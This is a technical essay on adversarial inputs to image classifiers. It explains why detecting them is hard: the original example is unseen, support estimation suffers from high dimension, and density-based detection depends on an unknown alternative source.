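# Can a single input be judged to lie near an unseen real example? The problem and its consequences for detecting adversarial inputs

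## What is an adversarial input, and why does its definition depend on an example nobody has seen?

A classifier is a function that gives an input one of a fixed set of labels: "stop sign" or "speed limit sign" for a photograph, "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. Most classifiers now learn this function from labelled examples. They can be very accurate on fresh inputs of the same kind and still fail on inputs that somebody has altered on purpose, even when the alteration is too small for a person to notice. An input altered in this way is an adversarial input. (Most papers write "adversarial example".)

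Building classifiers that resist such alterations has proved hard, so many researchers have tried to detect the altered inputs instead. A detector is a rule that accepts an input or rejects it as suspicious. But an input counts as adversarial because of how it relates to the unaltered original, which the detector never receives.

### Where the idea came from

Such attacks are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the earliest known ones to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li, and notes that by 2004 researchers had fooled the linear classifiers in spam filters. The current wave began in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Battista Biggio and colleagues searched for inputs that a model gets wrong. Both groups used gradients, which measure how each small change to the input affects the model's output. Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that an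 image-recognition network classified correctly, changed the pixels imperceptibly, and got different labels. They also coined the term "adversarial examples".

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the idea the form it has mostly kept: an adversarial input is an example from the dataset altered by the worst perturbation within a small limit. The paper's fast gradient sign method computes how the model's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer) would change with each pixel, then, in a single step, moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. One network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence before the step and "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after it. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a type of network that errs on about 1% of ordinary test digits got 89.4% of the altered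 ones wrong.

Goodfellow and colleagues use mostly arithmetic to explain why such small changes can alter a model's output. Suppose part of the model computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average size m. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction that matches the sign of its weight shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit ε on each pixel's change stays the same. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so with ε = 0.1 and m = 0.1 the sum moves by 7.84, although each pixel contributes only 0.01 on average.

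### The definition and its parts

The *data distribution* is the unknown probability distribution that generates the inputs a model should handle, along with their true labels. A *real example* is an input drawn from this distribution, and the *support* is the set of all inputs that can be drawn from it. The defender has observed a finite *sample* of real examples, and the rest are unobserved. An input drawn from a different distribution is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD.

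A *metric* is a rule for measuring the distance between two inputs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) lists the usual choices for images: L0 is the number of pixels that changed, L2 is straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. The *perturbation budget* ε is the largest distance an attacker may move a real example. The *ε-ball* around an example is the set of all inputs within that distance of it.

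With these in hand, an input x′ is adversarial for a model f if there is a real example x, with true label y, such that

$$d(x, x') \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq y.$$

The definition above uses y, the true label of x, and not the true label of x′. It is one of three definitions in use. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes them by what they compare with f(x′), the model's answer on x′. The "prediction change" definition compares it with f(x), the model's answer on the original. The "corrupted instance" definition, which is the one above, compares it with the true label of the original. The "error region" definition compares it with the true label of x′.

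For photographs, the choice of definition rarely matters. All three agree if the model is right about the original and small perturbations never change the true label, an assumption that Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity". They can disagree for other kinds of input. Suppose the inputs are strings of bits, and the true label is 1 exactly when certain chosen bits are all 1. Flipping one chosen bit in a string labeled 1 changes the true label to 0. A model that has learned the rule perfectly makes no errors, so it has no adversarial inputs under the error-region definition. Under the other two definitions, the flip is a successful attack because the model's answer, though correct, differs from the answer for the original string.

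Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition for this reason, and logically they seem to be right, but the definition is hard to apply in practice. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that labels for perturbed points are usually unavailable, so nobody can measure how often a model gets those points wrong. Borrowing the label from the original solves that problem but makes the definition depend on the original, because without x there is no label y, and therefore no fact about whether the model has erred.

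The remaining terms concern the detector. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, treats a detector as a classifier with one extra output, ⊥, which stands for *abstention*, a refusal to answer. Such a detector is robust on a real example x if it labels x itself correctly and, for every x′ within ε of x, either gives the label y or abstains. The share of real examples on which it manages this is its *robust accuracy*. (Tramèr proves that, computing time aside, this is equivalent to classifying correctly at half the distance.)

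The requirement on x itself is meant to rule out a detector that rejects everything. The *false alarm rate*, the share of real examples that a detector wrongly rejects, measures this problem separately, and it can be high. Carlini and Wagner tested detectors trained on examples of attacks, using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They found that catching 70% of the adversarial inputs meant rejecting 40% of the clean ones.

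An *adaptive attack* is one whose designer knows about the detector and tries to evade it. Carlini and Wagner examined a digit classifier with an additional class for adversarial inputs, which caught 98.5% of attacks when the attacker was unaware of it. When they applied the same attack algorithm to the defended model, it succeeded every time, and the average L2 distance from the original input rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Adaptive attacks defeated all ten detection methods in their study, so a high detection rate against an unaware attacker is weak evidence of security.

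### What the attacker has and the detector lacks

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, the online version of the group's 2013 work, write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. The attacker has a malicious file x⁰ and a score g, which is high for inputs that the classifier considers malicious, and looks for

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}.$$

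The algorithm takes a small step that lowers the score, measures the distance to the starting point x⁰, pulls the point back if it is too far away, and repeats. Because x⁰ is known, checking the distance constraint takes one subtraction.

The detector has x*, the model and a sample. To check the same constraint, it would have to compare x* with every real example that could exist, including those no one has recorded. Tramèr's definition of robustness also follows the attacker's order, first drawing a real example and then looking for the worst input around it. Experiments follow this order too. Researchers who test a detector make the adversarial inputs from known originals, so they know which inputs are adversarial, but someone running the detector on incoming traffic does not.

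The defender also doesn't necessarily have better information about the data distribution than the attacker. Biggio and colleagues consider an attacker who collects a separate sample from the same distribution, for instance by recording network traffic, and fits a density model to the legitimate part of it. A density model gives any input an estimated probability density, roughly a measure of how thickly real examples cluster around it. The attack then steers the input towards dense regions. This was meant to make the attack more reliable, since a classifier behaves erratically where it had little training data. As a side effect, the finished input resembles known legitimate ones, which is a problem for any detector that treats a typical appearance as evidence that an input is legitimate.

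### Three questions in one

"Is this input close to a real example?" and "is this input adversarial?" are easy to confuse, partly because the standard definition opens with closeness. It helps to split the matter up:

- Membership: is the input itself a real example?
- Proximity: does some real example lie within ε of it?
- Label conflict: does that nearby example have a true label different from the model's answer?

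For an adversarial input, the answers are typically no, yes, yes, though some adversarial inputs may turn out to be real examples themselves. For an unrelated input, such as random static sent to a digit classifier, the first two answers are no and the label question doesn't apply. For a clean input that the model handles correctly, the answers are yes, yes, no, because the input is itself a real example and so lies at distance zero from one.

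An input is therefore not suspicious merely because it lies near a real example. A detector that relied on nearness alone would treat real examples and adversarial inputs alike, either rejecting both or accepting both. A proximity test, if anyone can carry it out, can only separate these two groups from unrelated inputs. Telling a clean input from an adversarial one requires answering the other two questions.

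*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) expresses label conflict in terms of probability. An attacker makes an adversarial input by changing a valid one as little as possible, so the result need not be unusual under the data distribution as a whole. The paper's hypothesis is that the input will look like a typical member of its true class and an unusual member of the class the model predicts. Even if this is true, using it to detect adversarial inputs requires a good estimate of what each class looks like, which the defender must again get from a finite sample.

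### An example on the number line

Suppose inputs are single numbers. Real examples fill only the intervals from 0 to 1, where the true label is A, and from 3 to 4, where it is B. The budget is ε = 0.5. The model answers A below 1.2 and B above it, so it labels every real example correctly.

| Input | Model's answer | Itself real? | Real example within 0.5? | Conflicting label? | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
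| 0.8 | A | yes | yes | no | clean |
| 1.1 | A | no | yes (1.0) | no | perturbed, harmless |
| 1.3 | B | no | yes (1.0) | yes | adversarial |
| 2.0 | B | no | no | does not arise | unrelated |

The input 1.3 is adversarial because the model outputs B for it, while the real value 1.0, which is 0.3 away, has the label A. The data distribution never produces 1.3, so 1.3 has no true label of its own and can only take one from 1.0.

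A defender who does not know the intervals might have seen only 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 3.2 and 3.9. The observed value nearest to 1.3 is then 0.6, which is 0.7 away. That is more than ε, so the defender wrongly concludes that no real example is near.

A defender who rejects everything far from the sample would still be right to reject 1.3, but only by luck. If the sample had also contained 0.9, then 1.3 would lie 0.4 from an observed value and the same rule would accept it, so more data would have made this detector worse. The extra observation helps only a defender who also compares labels and notices that 0.9 is an A while the model labels 1.3 a B.

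The five observed values are also consistent with other possibilities. If class A ended at 0.7, the nearest real example to 1.3 would be 0.6 away, and 1.3 would be an unrelated input with no right answer. If, in addition, class B began at 1.3 and the defender had not yet seen any of its lower values, 1.3 would be a real example and the model would classify it correctly. The input, the model and the sample are the same in all these cases, so whether 1.3 is adversarial depends only on the unobserved examples.

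### Attackers who start somewhere else

So far the attacker has taken a real example and changed it by at most ε. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubt that many real attackers work like this. They found well over fifty papers on defences in which the attacker receives a random draw from the data distribution and may perturb it up to a set distance. They then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original, and could not find a compelling one.

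Their cases are fairly convincing. A spammer who wants to get an advertisement past a filter composes the image from scratch, so there is no original. A malware author can rewrite a program in any way that keeps it working, and has no reason to stay close to a malicious file picked at random. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match does start from a real video, but can crop it heavily or film it off a television screen, because viewers will put up with that. Even the stop sign, a common motivating example in this literature, fits the definition badly, because an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

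Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by how much freedom they have. The most restricted must make a change that no one can see. Others may change a given input in any way that preserves its content. Still others may submit any input that would not arouse suspicion, any input that carries a particular payload, or any input at all. Only the first group resembles the ε rule, and only loosely, because shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but changes most images by a large amount in every standard metric.

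They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. This works against any model with a nonzero error rate. The misclassified input is itself a real example, so under the definition above it is adversarial at distance zero, and checking whether it is real would not help.

Later evidence has mostly supported them. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector for phishing pages. The researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues as observing no concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients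 to evade an intrusion detector. This evidence calls for some caution, because an attack that leaves almost no visible trace is also the kind least likely to end up in a case study. Still, a defender who prepares only for small perturbations is preparing for a method that few known attackers use.

If attackers need not start from a real example, their input may lie far from every real example or happen to lie near one, and neither fact shows whether the model's answer is wrong. There is also no original example whose label can be compared with the model's. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that faces this problem because attackers can submit any image. The model must answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. An attack succeeds if a panel of human judges agrees unanimously that the image shows one of the two and the model confidently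 names the other. The judges therefore supply the correct label, which would otherwise come from the neighbouring real example. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the contest requires correct answers on 80% of a private set of clean images.

The remaining question is whether the model should answer this input at all or abstain. A defender without a panel of judges must still decide this from the input, the model and the sample, but now over a much larger range of possible inputs. Attackers like the boxing pirate still start from a real example, but have no limit on how much they change it. A version of proximity therefore still applies, because the input is an altered copy of a real example, but nobody knows how to write down the relevant distance.

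The restricted problem still has some value. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes robustness within an ε-ball as necessary but not sufficient, and reports that it remains largely unsolved. It is necessary because an attacker who may do anything may also make a small change to a real example, so a detector that fails against the restricted attacker also fails against a freer one with the same access to the model. Success against the restricted attacker does not guarantee success against the freer one. The strongest MNIST defence of its time had withstood many attempts to break it within its L∞ budget of 0.3, but its accuracy fell to zero when Gilmer and colleagues altered only background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, and left the digit untouched.

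## How much do observed examples reveal about where unobserved ones lie?

To decide whether an input is a real example, or lies within ε of one, a defender needs to know the support but has only a sample. Statisticians have worked on recovering a support from a sample since the 1960s.

### Balls around observed points

Devroye and Wise proposed the simplest estimate in 1980, with the detection of abnormal behaviour in a system as one use for it. Put a ball of radius r around each of the n observed examples and take the union:

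$$\hat S_n = \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} B(X_i, r).$$

A detector based on this accepts an input if some observed example lies within r of it. How well it works depends heavily on r. In the earlier number-line example, with real examples from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4, balls of radius 0.1 around the five observed values cover only half of the two intervals. With r = 0.5, the balls cover both intervals completely but also include many numbers that the distribution never produces, such as 1.05 and 2.8.

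With more data, the defender can shrink r and reduce both errors, as long as r shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/d). In d dimensions, n balls of radius r have a total volume proportional to n·rᵈ, and gaps remain between the balls unless this volume keeps growing. Under that condition, as *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* (2021) recounts, Devroye and Wise proved that the probability of the region where the estimate and the true support disagree goes to zero.

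Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, studies how often this detector will reject a real example. He calls this the "missing mass", the probability that a new example lies farther than r from every observed one. It can be estimated by the share of observed examples that have no other observed example within r. Maurer proves that the typical (root-mean-square) error of this estimate is at most √(7/n) for n observed examples, whatever the distribution and the dimension. With 50,000 examples, the bound is about 1.2 percentage points.

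So a defender can know quite accurately how many real examples the balls miss without knowing where the missed ones are. The figure also applies only to the sample the defender has. Maurer describes a distribution that mostly produces points on the surface of a sphere of radius 1, in very many dimensions, and occasionally produces the exact centre. Random points on such a sphere lie about 1.41 apart, so with r = 1.2 and a modest sample the false alarm rate is almost 100%. If the sample happens to include the centre, that single point reduces the rate to zero, because every other point is within distance 1 of it. No method can reliably predict, for every distribution, the average rate over samples of a given size.

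### Settling for most of the support

A defender who can tolerate some false alarms can estimate a *minimum-volume set* instead of the whole support. This is the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the probability, say 95%. It leaves out the places where real examples are rarest, which are also the hardest to learn about from a sample.

The one-class support vector machine is a practical method in this spirit. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, the paper that introduced it, sets out to find a simple region that a new real example will fall outside with a probability fixed in advance. The method learns a function that is positive inside the region and negative outside:

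$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x) - \rho.$$

Here k measures the similarity between two inputs, the weights αᵢ are zero for many observed examples, and ρ is a threshold. If k decreases with distance, the resulting region resembles a union of balls with blurred edges, in which some observed points have more weight than others. Training also penalises complicated functions, which smooths the boundary.

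Both ideas let the defender control false alarms, but not how many unreal inputs fall inside the region, because the sample contains no unreal inputs to learn from.

### How dimension enters the exponent

Convergence guarantees are of little use if convergence takes more data than anyone could collect. Statisticians often measure the error of an estimated support by its *Hausdorff distance* from the true support, the farthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019) cites a 2004 result by Cuevas and Rodríguez-Casal that this error shrinks in proportion to (log n / n)^(1/d) for the union of balls. *Optimal rates of convergence for persistence diagrams in Topological Data Analysis* (2013) points out that, by this measure, drawing the balls brings no improvement over the list of observed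 points.

If the boundary of the support is also smooth enough for a ball of fixed size to roll along it, inside and outside, a different estimator achieves a better rate, n^(−2/(d+1)). These rates also assume that real examples don't thin out towards the edge of the support. Real data may well violate this assumption, since unusual examples are rare almost by definition. The general form of the assumption is called "standardness", and *On standardness and the non-estimability of certain functionals of a set* (2023) discusses its role.

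Density estimation has the same problem. For a function with γ derivatives in d dimensions, the best achievable squared error shrinks as n^(−2γ/(2γ+d)). *Optimal rates of convergence for convex set estimation from support functions* (2011) compares its own rate with this standard one. In all three formulas, the dimension is in the denominator of the exponent, so the error shrinks much more slowly as d grows. The table below shows how many times larger a sample must be to halve the error. It ignores logarithms, takes γ = 2, and measures error by the Hausdorff distance for the supports and the root-mean-square error for the density.

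| Dimension | Union of balls | Support with smooth boundary | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 45 | 128 |
| 26 | 67 million | 12,000 | 33,000 |
| 3,072 | 10^925 | 10^463 | 10^463 |

The last row is the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels.

### Counting the balls

Rates leave out constants, so it is worth doing the count directly for a realistic budget. Scale every pixel value to lie between 0 and 1, measure distance by the largest change to any one value (L∞), and take ε = 8/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10. In this metric a ball of radius ε is a small cube with side 2ε, so its volume is (2ε)ᵈ. The unit cube has volume 1. Covering it therefore takes at least

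$$\left(\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\right)^d \approx 15.9^{\,d}$$

balls. This number is the *covering number*, or strictly a lower bound on it. For d = 3 it is about 4,000. For d = 4 it is about 64,500, which is already more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. For d = 10 it is about 10¹², and for d = 3,072 about 10^3694.

These figures overstate how much of the space a real sample covers, because they assume the examples are arranged in a perfect grid. When examples are drawn at random, the balls around them overlap. If real examples were distributed uniformly over a four-dimensional cube, the balls around 50,000 of them would cover about 54% of it. In ten dimensions, a new example would have about a one in 21 million chance of landing within ε of an observed one.

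Perhaps a detector can afford to leave some pieces uncovered, if few real examples fall there. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, give a bound that allows for this. Cut the support into N pieces, each small enough that any two points in it lie within ε of each other. A piece with probability p causes false alarms only if all n observations missed it, so on average it contributes at most p(1 − p)ⁿ. Whatever p is, this never exceeds 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. Adding up the pieces gives

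$$\text{expected false alarm rate} \le \frac{N}{e\,n}.$$

Dividing the unit cube into pieces of side ε gives 32 pieces along each dimension. With 50,000 observations, the bound is 24% in three dimensions, but in four it exceeds 100% and is useless. The true value could still be far below the bound if the distribution is uneven, as it certainly is for real data.

### Do images have few enough dimensions?

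Real images don't fill the cube, because almost every point in it looks like static. If real images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions, the formulas should use the dimension of that surface, called the *intrinsic dimension*, instead of the number of pixels.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from distances between neighbouring images. The idea is that doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours if the data lie along a curve, quadruples it on an ordinary surface, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in d dimensions. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the distances from x to its nearest neighbour, its second nearest and so on, the estimate from the k nearest neighbours is

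$$\hat d(x) = \frac{k-1}{\log(R_k/R_1) + \log(R_k/R_2) + \cdots + \log(R_k/R_{k-1})}.$$

"The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning" (Pope et al., 2021) estimates an intrinsic dimension of 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 values each. The estimates vary with k, the number of nearest neighbors used to compute them. Pope et al. checked the method on dog pictures made by an image generator with only ten of its input numbers varying, and the estimate settled around 10. They also trained classifiers on generated images and found that raising the intrinsic dimension increased the amount of data needed, while raising the number of pixels made little difference.

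This explains much of how networks learn to classify images from so few examples, but it helps much less with coverage at scale ε. For CIFAR-10, the count is about 4 × 10¹⁵ balls with 13 dimensions and about 2 × 10³¹ with 26. MNIST is the only case where the count comes close to the number of training images. With the lowest estimate, 7 dimensions, and the larger budget of 0.1 that researchers often use for MNIST, the count is 78,125, against 60,000 training images. With 13 dimensions it is 1.2 billion. These counts use a unit cube as a crude stand-in for a curved surface, which could be larger or smaller, so only the exponential growth should be taken seriously.

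Newer estimates are mostly higher. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) used the angles between neighbours as well as the distances. Variants of their method give 16 to 34 for two CIFAR-10 classes and 21 to 59 for two ImageNet classes. They also explain that distances alone tend to give estimates that are too low because, in high dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours are so far away that they span a sizeable part of the support, so the formula no longer describes a small neighbourhood. This weakens the reply, because the estimates are least trustworthy when the sample is sparse, which is the situation in question. The estimates are also sensitive to image processing. Adjusting all the koala photographs to the same contrast moved one of the estimates for that class from 25 to 72.

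Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, offer another way to estimate the dimension. When a little noise moves an image off the surface of real images, the model's correction points back towards that surface. The corrections therefore show which directions lead off the surface, and the number of remaining directions is its dimension. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites estimates of 66 for handwritten 1s and 152 for handwritten 9s, and describes the older neighbour-based figures as severe underestimates. At 66 dimensions, the MNIST count is about 10⁴⁶.

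These estimates are themselves uncertain. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, note that the original proof behind a leading diffusion-based method covered only flat surfaces. *Energy Matching* (2025) argues that the estimates become unreliable on the surface itself because diffusion models never learn the correction for zero noise. Nobody knows the intrinsic dimension of handwritten digits to within a factor of ten. But every estimate except the lowest one for MNIST implies that the sample is too small by orders of magnitude.

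### What distances in real datasets look like

Direct measurements are better evidence than the counts, which rest on a model of the support. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) used the L∞ metric to measure how close images with different labels come to each other in four datasets. The table shows these results, except for the last column, which comes from *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024). That paper gave each test image the label of its nearest training image and counted the mistakes. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet classes.

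| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Test images whose nearest training image has another label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 82% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | not measured |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 79% |

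(Park and colleagues head their column "accuracy" but discuss it as an error rate, and 82% accuracy would be far too high for so crude a method. Yang and colleagues removed a handful of duplicate or very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.)

The distances between classes exceed 2ε everywhere, so the ε-balls around two images with different labels never overlap. Yang and colleagues prove that if this holds for the whole support, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. If the classes are at least 2r apart, the classifier can give every input the label of the class whose support is nearest. A real example that an attacker has moved by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so the label is right. Consistent with this, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) finds by a different method that CIFAR-10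 classifiers face no unavoidable error until the budget reaches about 0.2.

Yang and colleagues note that they measured samples, while the theorem is about supports. This matters because the smallest distance in a sample can fall but not rise as the sample grows. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports 0.27 for a subset of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with the 0.212 that Yang and colleagues found in the full training set. For 10,000 traffic-sign images it reports only 0.07, barely above the 0.063 that a budget of 8/255 requires. Still, if images from different classes come closer than this, they are rare enough not to appear in the test sets.

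The table also gives a minimum distance from many test images to their nearest training image of any class. If that training image has the wrong label, it must be at least as far away as the smallest distance between any test image and a training image of another class. So at least 82% of CIFAR-10 test images have no training image within 0.220, which is seven times ε. For Restricted ImageNet, at least 79% have none within 0.224, about 45 times ε. Even on MNIST, where the covering count looked almost promising, 21% have none within 0.812, though moving a pen stroke by one pixel can turn a black pixel white and so make the L∞ distance large even between similar digits.

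Classes can be far enough apart for robust classification even though a new image usually has no training image anywhere near it. Suppose two long parallel roads run 200 metres apart, each with a lamp post every few kilometres. Anyone with a map can tell which road a walker belongs to, even if the walker has strayed 30 metres to one side. Someone who has only a list of lamp posts will usually find the nearest one a kilometre or so away, quite possibly on the other road. The map represents the support, which the classifier in the theorem uses, and the lamp posts represent the sample. Yang and colleagues note that this classifier coincides with copying the label of the nearest observed example only when the data are unlimited or the class supports are known. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) likewise proves that copying is robust on training images for any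 sample, but on test images only as the sample grows without limit.

Copying the nearest observed example's label requires less data than finding a neighbour within ε, and *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) derives how much less. Let g be the gap between classes, and suppose every real example has an observed example of its own class within δ. An input within ε of a real example is then at most ε + δ from an observed example of the right class and at least g − ε from any of the wrong class. The copied label is therefore correct if ε + δ < g − ε, or equivalently δ < g − 2ε. For CIFAR-10 this allows δ to be almost 0.15, nearly five times ε. In 13 dimensions, the number of examples needed for the unit cube falls from 4 × 10¹⁵ to about 7 million, still far more than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training examples.

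Judging proximity requires recognising every input within ε of any real example. These inputs fill a region that extends off the data surface in all the directions of pixel space that don't run along it. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) shows that at realistic sample sizes, ε-balls around the training points cover almost none of this region.

According to these measurements, no radius works well for the union-of-balls detector. With r = ε = 0.031, it rejects at least 82% of clean CIFAR-10 images. To accept most of them, it needs a radius of at least 0.22, which is too large to detect a change of size ε. If a clean image lies at least ε inside the edge of the accepted region, the detector also accepts every copy of it perturbed by at most ε.

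Doing better means inferring where real examples lie between the observed ones. Neural networks can do this to some extent, or they couldn't classify new images, but they do it much less well at the precision that robustness demands. Yang and colleagues tested adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst perturbation it can find for each training image. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was about 93% for training images and 44% for test images. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) finds that test images far from the training data, as measured inside the network, are the most likely to be vulnerable. On MNIST, the paper's attack could produce such images just by rescaling and shifting the pixel values of ordinary digits, which keeps them legible but moves them far from the training data.

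## Can one input be tested without knowing what it might be instead?

The methods so far describe where real examples lie and treat everything else as suspicious. But a detector has to decide whether an input came from the data distribution or from some other source, and a sample of real examples contains no information about that other source.

This would be a problem even for a defender who knew the data distribution exactly. Suppose inputs are single numbers and real examples follow N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A defender who tolerates a 5% false alarm rate can reject any set of values with a total probability of 5% under N(0,1), and there are many such sets. The table shows the share of inputs that three of these sets catch from three other sources: a bell curve centred on 2, one centred on −2, and a broken sensor that always reports almost exactly 0.

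| Reject x if it is | False alarms | Caught from N(2,1) | Caught from N(−2,1) | Caught from the broken sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 1.645 | 5% | 64% | 0.01% | 0% |
| above 1.96 or below −1.96 | 5% | 52% | 52% | 0% |
| between −0.063 and 0.063 | 5% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 100% |

The only rule here that detects the sensor is the one that rejects the values closest to the mean, even though those values are the most typical. N(0,1) alone gives no reason to prefer one rule over another, so the choice depends entirely on what else might be sending inputs.

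### The Bayes ratio

Let p(x) be the density of real examples, p(x | other) the density of inputs from the other source, and π the share of all inputs that come from that source. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that an input x is not a real example:

$$\frac{P(\text{other} \mid x)}{P(\text{real} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{p(x \mid \text{other})}{p(x)}.$$

The factor with π is the same for every input, so the ratio of densities alone determines which inputs are more suspicious. Neyman and Pearson proved that, for any given false alarm rate, rejecting the inputs with the highest ratio catches the most inputs from the other source. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use the ratio in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* to argue that even a perfect estimate of p(x) would not solve OOD detection, because p(x) is only the denominator and in general does not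 determine the numerator.

Many detectors nevertheless reject inputs just because p(x) is low. This is the same as using the ratio with p(x | other) set to a constant c, since c/p(x) is largest where p(x) is smallest. Rejecting inputs this way therefore implicitly assumes that other inputs are spread evenly over the whole space.

What counts as "evenly" depends on how the inputs are written down. Li and colleagues point out that changing the coordinates changes p(x) but leaves the ratio alone. If u = g(x) is the new coordinate, both densities get divided by the same stretching factor |g′(x)|, which cancels:

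$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{other}) \,/\, |g'(x)|}{p(x) \,/\, |g'(x)|} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{other})}{p(x)}.$$

An extreme case is replacing each number with its percentile among real examples. The percentiles of real examples are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so every possible input now has the same density and a low-density detector can't tell them apart. The change of units loses no information, and the ratio still works as before. With images, even an arbitrary choice such as recording brightness on a logarithmic scale can change which pictures have low density.

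### Two bell curves

Li and colleagues illustrate the point with real examples from N(0,1) and other inputs from N(2,1). The ratio is

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{other})}{p(x)} = \frac{e^{-(x-2)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = e^{2x-2}.$$

It grows with x, so the best suspicion score is x itself. Its AUROC is the probability that a random other input is larger than a random real one. Their difference has mean 2 and variance 2, so this probability is Φ(√2) ≈ 0.921, where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from N(0,1) falls below z.

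Now score inputs by the exact density of the real data, with low density as suspicious. The density falls off equally on both sides of 0, so 2 and −2 get the same score. By the ratio they are very different: 2 is about seven times likelier to arise from the other source than from the data distribution, and −2 is about 400 times less likely. Under the density score, an other input y looks more suspicious than a real example x when |y| > |x|, which happens when y − x and y + x have the same sign. These are independent, each with mean 2 and variance 2, so the AUROC is

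$$\Phi(\sqrt2)^2 + \left(1-\Phi(\sqrt2)\right)^2 \approx 0.855.$$

A deliberately wrong model of the real data does better. Suppose the defender models real examples as N(μ,1). As μ moves left, low density increasingly indicates that an input lies far to the right, and the ranking approaches that of the ratio. With μ = −1, the AUROC is already 0.919. Li and colleagues note that the best choice is μ = −∞, which is the worst possible description of the data, and report a similar conflict in density models trained on photographs.

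The wrong model does better only because the other inputs happen to lie on the right. If they came from N(−2,1), scoring by x would give an AUROC of 0.079, far worse than chance, while the exact density would still give 0.855. If both sources were equally common, the likelihood ratio would depend only on |x|, and the density ranking would be the best possible. The density score is therefore a sensible choice for a defender who does not know which side the other inputs will lie on, although it lowers the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.855 when they lie on the right.

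Even the ratio cannot separate the two curves completely, because they overlap. For a rule that rejects the values in a set A, the false alarm rate plus the miss rate is

$$P_{\text{real}}(A) + 1 - P_{\text{other}}(A).$$

The sum of the false alarm rate and the miss rate is smallest when A contains exactly the values that are more likely under the other source, which here are all values above 1. Both rates are then 0.159, for a total of 0.317, and no test of a single draw can do better. If the defender has ten draws and knows that they all come from the same source, the ten likelihood ratios multiply, and their product depends only on the mean of the draws. That mean has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the threshold of 1 is more than three standard deviations from both 0 and 2, and the total falls to about 0.002.

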